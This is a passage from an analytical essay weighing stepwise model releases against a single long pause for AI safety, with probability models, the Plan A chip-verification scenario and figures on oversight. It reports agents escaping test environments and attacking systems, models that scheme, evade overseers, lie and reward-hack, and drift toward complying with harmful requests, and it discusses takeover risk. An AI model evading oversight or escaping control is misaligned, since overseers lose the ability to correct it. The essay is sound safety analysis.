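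The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU could act against a product but not against the unreleased model that helped build it.

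### The agreement in Plan A

None of these measures would hold back a Chinese developer for years. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario, also called Plan A, that tries to show how an agreement could. It belongs to the strong-cooperation case in Greenblatt's list of plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the plan would work.

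The US and China do not trust each other in the scenario, so each wants protection even if the other does everything it can to cheat. They start with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can send inspectors to all of them and allow sales only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which need as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of the chips.

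The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. Monitoring equipment shows each government what the other is training. The AI Futures Project thinks this equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Existing companies continue to train and sell AI, but under a shared capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

In the mid-2030s they stop raising AI capability when it is at about the level of the most gifted people. The pause is meant to last about ten years, although in the scenario itself people hand some powers to fully aligned AI around 2040. The AIs spend the pause working on alignment inside secure data centres.

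The length of the pause depends partly on the 1.5% of chips left unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid that share of its computing power and used it for a secret project, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a similar answer. With as much research labour as before and 1.5% of the computing power, progress would be about 15% as fast, so work that would take two years at full scale would take about 13. AI workers also need chips, so the secret project would probably be even slower. But if inspectors missed 10% of the chips rather than 1.5%, the same work would take under six years.

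The scenario also assumes that an unusually wise American president proposes the deal and that China accepts. China has fairly plausible reasons to accept, since it has its own worries about AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The US, however, would have to give up its lead and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, where they might learn its secrets.

The agreement then has to survive. Arms control between the US and Russia lasted for decades before it collapsed, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Advances in technology also make an agreement harder to enforce. If training a dangerous AI someday takes only a university department's computers, inspectors cannot find every place where someone might do it. Both risks are reasons to use the time quickly, and they explain why the scenario keeps raising the ceiling before the pause.

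### Objections to slowing down

Competition law is an obstacle to any agreement among companies. Rivals that agree to delay their products look much like a cartel, whatever their motives, and Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that imposes the delay would remove this obstacle, and limits that companies adopt individually might too. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits of this second kind. But a company can drop its own limits whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

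A more common objection is that rivals outside the agreement will overtake the companies inside it. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a waiting period cut their pace in half and Chinese developers continued at full speed, that lead would last between one and two years. With the 14-day wait and a new model every 60 days, it would last at least two and a half years. So American companies could slow down moderately for a while without China's agreement and still keep their lead, but they would lose it if they paused for ten years.

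Amodei wants to extend that time by tightening controls on chip exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills Amodei supports for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls might also give the US something to offer in negotiations, but they may persuade Chinese leaders that talk of slowing down is another way to keep China behind.

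Open-weight models also weaken a rule, because once people have downloaded a model, no regulator can recall it or prevent them from training it further. Under a limit on pretraining loss, a developer could legally publish a model whose loss is just above the limit, and others could then add the kind of reinforcement learning that separates GPT-4o from o3. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover what people do after pretraining or restrict which models developers may publish. The chip controls in Plan A would be more effective, because large-scale further training also needs a large data centre.

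Some critics distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that each of the September steps benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. Karpf compares embedded evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have power because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there.

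Amodei's November principles address part of this. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, government or licensed testers could block a model, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The principles do not specify who pays the evaluators or how to keep them from leaving to work for the companies they examine. The dispute over tokens shows that a technical choice can unintentionally favour one company, which is a good reason to have someone without a stake choose the measure.

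The last objection is that a country has to race at full speed to defend itself. If hostile states or criminals will soon have powerful AI, defenders need better AI first. OpenAI's leaders list defence against cyberattacks among their reasons to keep building smarter models, and Amodei thinks well-made AI will be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

This is a strong reason to let defenders use the best models early, but a weaker reason to build the next model as fast as possible. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not apply to security work, and the company's existing models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Speed also puts defenders at risk, since each new model may give attackers new methods before anyone has repaired the old weaknesses. The objection is strongest against a long halt that a hostile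 state could evade, so its force depends mainly on how well inspectors can find hidden chips.

### Which plan each measure helps

| Measure | Generational plan | One-shot plan |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Check each model, and how the company trained it, before the next | Could assure rivals that the contained AI is working only on a safe successor |
| A wait before a new model improves the next | Gives safety researchers the first use of every model | Slows rivals a little, but they keep advancing |
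| Capability limits that rise after safety tests | Fit the plan closely, if each rise is small | Help only if the limit stays in place for years |
| EU powers over the market | Give regulators real influence over a company with European customers | Have little force against a developer that sells nothing |
| A long, verified halt | Gives time to study current models, but stops the series of new ones | Provides the closed design period |

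Most of the measures companies and governments have adopted or proposed suit a generational plan, because they assume that new models will keep arriving. Several short delays cannot replace the one long halt that a one-shot plan needs. A one-shot developer would take about two and a half years to do 25 years of human work at ten times human speed. Ten 90-day delays would add up to that much time, but rivals would train a more capable model after each delay, and the developer's design might be out of date before it was finished.

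Plan A includes both approaches. Until the mid-2030s, the two countries raise the ceiling step by step, as in a generational plan. They then hold it in place and use contained AIs to work on the next stage, an approach much closer to a one-shot plan.

A long halt to make time for a one-shot plan also needs an exception, because somebody has to run a very capable AI while everyone else stops. If a single company does this, its rivals have to believe that it won't use the AI to get ahead and that they will share in whatever it builds. Plan A avoids putting one company in this position by letting both countries use AI up to the same ceiling and inspect each other's work.

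## What happens when the same pressure falls on both plans?

A simple model can compare both plans by the same measure. A plan succeeds in the model if the developer ends up with a highly capable AI that people can trust to carry on the safety work. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, so it is useful mainly for showing how the comparison shifts when they change.

### A model of both plans

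A one-shot developer finishes its closed design period with probability *q*, and the successor is then safe with probability *s*. If a rival or an investor cuts the period short, the developer falls back on a hurried alternative, such as building the half-checked design, which works with probability *r*. Its overall chance of success is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

A generational developer needs *n* models in a row to turn out well. If each one has a probability *p* of going wrong beyond repair, the chance of success is

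(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *s* is 0.9, *r* is 0.4 and *n* is 6. The one-shot plan then succeeds 55% of the time if *q* is 0.3 and 80% if *q* is 0.8. The table gives the value of *q* at which the two plans are equally likely to succeed.

| Risk per model (*p*) | Generational plan succeeds | *q* the one-shot plan needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 0.97 |
| 5% | 74% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.26 |
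| 15% | 38% | None; the fallback alone does better |

Pressure lowers *q* in the one-shot plan and raises *p* in the generational plan. Small changes in *p* matter a great deal because the developer takes that risk six times. If *p* rises from 5% to 6%, the generational plan loses about 4.5 percentage points. The one-shot plan loses that much only if *q* falls by nine points.

Setting *s* to 0.9 favors the one-shot plan, since *s* describes a system that nobody has seen running. If *s* were 0.75, *q* would have to exceed 0.96 to beat the 5% case, and if *s* were below about 0.74, the one-shot plan could not beat it at all. The required *q* also depends on the fallback. With *s* at 0.9, the developer needs a *q* of 0.76 if *r* is 0.2, and 0.45 if *r* is 0.6.

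### Turning up the pressure

Both plans face the same pressure if, in each case, a rival catches up after *M* months on average and is equally likely to do so at any moment. A design period of *T* months then finishes in time with probability e^(−*T*/*M*).

Suppose that one in ten of the generational developer's models has a fatal fault, that testers take two months on average to find it, and that any fault they find gets fixed. If the developer has time to test each model for a sixth of *M*, the risk per model is 0.1 × e^(−*M*/12).

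| Average time until a rival catches up | One-shot, 6-month design period | One-shot, 30-month design period | Generational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 79% | 54% | 92% |
| 12 months | 70% | 44% | 80% |
| 6 months | 58% | 40% | 69% |
| 3 months | 47% | 40% | 61% |

When the average falls from 12 months to 6, the generational plan and the shorter one-shot plan each lose 11 or 12 points. The generational plan is ahead in every row, but only because of the assumption about faults. If one model in five had a fatal fault, the generational plan would succeed 63% of the time in the 12-month row and 36% in the 3-month row, and the six-month one-shot plan would beat it in both.

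The 30-month column represents the time needed to do 25 years of human work at ten times human speed. With a lead the size companies have now, a one-shot plan of that length almost never finishes, and its chance of success is little better than the fallback's.

The table also omits a difference in what the developer knows. A company that abandons a design period knows it has done so, and can warn others or ask a government for help. But a company that tests for one month instead of two still ends up with a model that has passed its tests, so it can't observe that its risk has risen from 3.7% to 6.1%.

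### Faults that pass from one model to the next

The formula for the generational plan assumes that each model fails or succeeds independently of the others. Dependence between models can improve the plan's odds. If the six models can fail only through one shared mistake, and that mistake has a 5% chance of being present, the plan succeeds 95% of the time instead of 74%. Dependence does harm when a fault in one model makes the next more likely to fail, which can happen if developers train new models on the output of old ones.

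An experiment from October 2026 shows how such a fault can grow. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a method that trains a model on its own answers. The model answers a request with a short cue attached, such as the word "Excellent", and then learns to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model produces the answers for the next round.

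The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely, so the training data began as a set of safe answers. After many rounds with "Excellent" as the cue, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 94% of 440 other harmful requests, up from 26%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 complied with 97%, up from 31%. A simulated user who praised the refusals had a similar but weaker effect. The problem was worse in larger models. The models stayed as good at mathematics and at following instructions, so tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

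The models were small, and each round was a small training update, far less than a new commercial generation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported each model's results from the stage of training where it did worst. Harmless requests produced the effect when an algorithm selected them, but not when they were chosen at random. An ordinary refusal test would have revealed the problem long before compliance reached 94%, so the experiment is mainly a warning about faults that nobody has a test for.

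Some faults might spread through data that looks unrelated to them. In 2025 research on "subliminal learning", a model prompted to be obsessed with cats generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, a developer could prevent this kind of spread by fine-tuning all of a model's weights instead.

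Comparing each model only with its predecessor makes slow drift hard to see. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that scores no more than three points worse than the last on a safety test. After six new models, the score could be 18 points lower without any model failing the check. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding AI that improves itself, avoids this by measuring drift from the original model. OpenAI took the riskier approach of comparing GPT-6 Astra only with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on the tests OpenAI reported.

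The one-shot plan is less exposed to inherited faults. Its contained AI could pass a fault to the successor, but only once, and the developer distrusts that AI from the beginning. Under the generational plan, a fault has six chances to spread, and the developer trusts its models more over time. If there is also a 10% chance that the first model is already scheming and corrupts all the later ones, the generational plan's chance of success in the 5% case falls from 74% to 66%.

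### Do later steps get safer or more dangerous?

*p* is unlikely to stay constant. Developers learn from each model, which should reduce the risk in later ones, but later models are also more capable and harder to check. The direction of the change can matter more than the starting point. If *p* starts at 5% and falls by a third with each model, the plan succeeds 87% of the time. If it starts at 2% but grows by half with each model, it reaches 15% by the sixth, and the plan succeeds 65% of the time.

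Redwood Research calls the hopeful case a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. It need not be perfect, because each generation repairs some of the faults of the last. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to get into. An AI just outside it would build successors slightly worse than itself, and *p* would grow.

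The size of each step matters as well. With a fixed *p*, the formula wrongly implies that fewer releases are always better, when a larger jump between models is harder to oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, work out this trade-off for a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Their chance of success is also a product over all the steps, but the chance at each step is

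1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is how far the stronger AI's skill at evading oversight exceeds the overseer's skill at catching it, in the Elo points that chess players use for ratings.

In one of the paper's examples, the final AI is 500 points more capable overall than the first overseer, and 300 points better at evading than the overseer is at catching it. Overseeing the final AI in a single step succeeds 15% of the time by the paper's formula. Using two steps raises this to 18% because each involves a much smaller gap. With three steps it falls to 16%, and with four to 14%, because there are more chances to fail. A rival can therefore do harm by pushing a developer to make larger jumps or to release more models than it can check properly.

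Engels and colleagues also used four games between language models to estimate how often oversight succeeds across a total gap of 400 points. Their estimates were 52% for debates and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. These rates are far below the 95% per model assumed above, but they apply to an AI that is trying its hardest to evade its overseer. If only one model in twenty did so, the chance that a given model would try and succeed across this gap would be between 2.4% and 4.5%.

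Learning favours the generational plan, while growing difficulty gives the one-shot plan a limited advantage. The final AI is just as hard to align if a developer reaches it in one jump, but the one-shot developer has more time to think about that jump, provided that nobody cuts that time short.

### Warning signs

Not every failure is beyond repair. If a warning sign appears in time, the developer can go back and repeat the step. When the developer notices a share *w* of failures and retries each time, a step succeeds with probability

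(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pw*).

When *p* is 10% and no failures give a warning, all six steps succeed 53% of the time. This rises to 72% if half of the failures give a warning, and to 88% if 80% do.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, is fairly optimistic that warning signs would come before a catastrophe. Barak cannot rule out a catastrophe without warning, but considers it less likely after the experience of recent years. Current models lie, disobey and cheat for rewards, but Barak considers none of this adversarial misalignment yet.

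Each plan would reveal some warning signs that the other would miss. Wide use is good at exposing rare faults. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in 10,000 internal tests, but would appear about 100 times in ten million conversations with customers. A one-shot developer gets no such evidence about its successor. But it works with the same contained AI for months or years, and might see a slow change in behaviour that no one would notice if the model were replaced every two months. If that AI tried to escape or to corrupt the design, the attempt would be a very informative warning.

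A generational developer probably gets more warnings in total, but its early models may be too weak to scheme, so finding no scheming in them is weak evidence about the later ones. The formula also omits the risk that repeated retraining teaches models to look good on the tests without removing a hidden fault. Suppose 10% of candidate models have such a fault and the tests catch 80% of those. About 2% of the models that pass will still have it. If retraining reduces the share caught to 40%, the figure rises to about 6%. A developer in a hurry is more likely to stop at the first version that passes and less likely to find out why the earlier ones failed.

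### Advance in steps, then stop once

These results suggest a combined plan. If the early steps are fairly safe and the late ones are not, a developer could advance through ordinary releases and then use all of its remaining lead when the danger starts to rise.

Redwood Research recommends something close to this. It calls handoff "deferring" to AIs, and thinks people should defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job, which is roughly the level of the best human experts. Less capable AIs are less likely to be scheming, easier to check, and less dangerous if stolen.

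Redwood Research expects the extra speed of a more capable AI to matter little. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handoff, and the AIs then have a year's worth of human work to do. AIs at 20 times human speed finish it in 18 days, and AIs at 500 times human speed finish it in less than a day. Either way, the three months of human preparation make up most of the delay. The first AIs can also decide later, after extensive study, whether to hand over to a more capable AI.

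Most of the lead should go into preparing the handoff, with some kept for the AIs that take charge. Redwood Research guesses that after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. Greenblatt's figure for a company acting alone is a lead of two to nine months, so keeping one month for the AIs would leave people one to eight months to prepare.

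The guess depends heavily on "a good start". Redwood Research sets scheming aside for most of its discussion, but expects scheming to be most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead. If the chance of a good start is 50%, the overall chance is about 45%. The one month also looks too short if a large amount of work remains. To do 25 years of human work in a month, the AIs would have to work 300 times faster than people. A smaller speedup might be enough if they could use the month to gain more time.

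Preparing to defer would also be hard, because people first have to test how the AIs handle long, open-ended projects that nobody can score. A month-long trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of work, but people might need months or years to judge the result. Redwood Research expects this testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it, and much easier if they have a few years.

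### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed version of the combined plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project published its scenario of a US–China agreement in July 2026. A supplement to the scenario, the alignment roadmap, describes what a responsible company should do without such an agreement. One of the scenario's authors explains in the discussion under *AI 2040* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the agreement would provide. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt among the scenario's authors, so the roadmap is not independent support for Redwood Research's view.

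The roadmap assumes a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company goes through four phases:

1. It prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive.
2. It keeps building more capable models, while using them for safety research under close control.
3. It stops when a model has the minimum general capability needed to take over safety research, and spends most of its remaining lead making that model trustworthy.
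4. It hands over, leaving the AIs some of the lead.

The case for stopping so late is that a month of delay yields more research when AI can do more of the work. If AI triples the speed of safety research, a five-month pause provides 15 months of human work, and at ten times human speed it provides more than four years. Waiting until AI is even more capable would increase the danger from a scheming model without helping much, since people could not check the extra research any faster. Under the roadmap, a company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier, and a company that could no longer control its models might have to.

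We can use the model from the start of this comparison to see when such a plan is worthwhile. Suppose the developer releases three AI models and then pauses, with *q* at 0.8, *s* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.4 for the pause. Suppose also that the AIs that then take over have a 90% chance of managing the rest, as in Redwood Research's guess.

| How the risk per model changes | Six releases | Three releases, a pause and a handoff |
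|---|---|---|
| Starts at 5%, falls by a third each time | 87% | 65% |
| Stays at 2% | 89% | 68% |
| Starts at 2%, grows by half each time | 65% | 65% |
| Starts at 5%, grows by half each time | 30% | 56% |

The combined plan is worth having only if the later models are much more dangerous than the early ones. It has a better fallback than a pure one-shot plan, because a company that has to end its pause early still has customers and a working series of models. Raising *r* to 0.6 to reflect this increases the 65% in the third row to 69%.

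Even its authors do not consider the roadmap safe. They call it a rough draft and think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome for a company that follows it, because a lead of a few months is too short for the work. They recommend it as the best use of that lead, but would much prefer the agreement.

### Would a company stop there?

A company that releases models regularly can pause more easily than a one-shot developer, because it can keep selling its existing models and has practice in testing. But if it normally releases a model every two months, a six-month pause would mean skipping three releases, and the delays of 2026 lasted only weeks.

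The company would be pausing when its best model could do the most to extend its lead, because a model that can take over safety research can probably take over much of capability research too. A rival that reached the same level a few months later might not pause at all.

Redwood Research expects companies to be biased towards building more capable models, sometimes using safety as the excuse, and towards putting off a deliberate handoff to AIs. Such a handoff sounds more frightening to the public than training a stronger model, even when it is less dangerous. The roadmap similarly predicts that companies will pass the stopping point without making a decision, and that people will gradually lose control of the work as they become too slow to follow it.

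Leaders may also have different priorities from their safety staff. Redwood Research imagines an executive who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance with no takeover risk. Such an executive might hand over to trustworthy AIs and then ignore their advice to slow down.

If the company fails to stop, the result may be worse than under an ordinary generational plan. Managers who expect a long pause later have a reason to leave difficult safety work until then. If that raised the starting risk from 2% to 4%, and the risk still grew by half with each model, the chance of getting through six models would fall from 65% to 39%.

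A company could commit in advance to stopping at a measurable trigger, such as AI making its researchers ten times as productive, but the right number would be hard to choose. One of the roadmap's authors gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for the speed-up at the stopping point, and Anthropic's staff already report a speed-up of about 12 times. Managers who wanted to train one more model could easily find a credible estimate that put the stopping point after that model.
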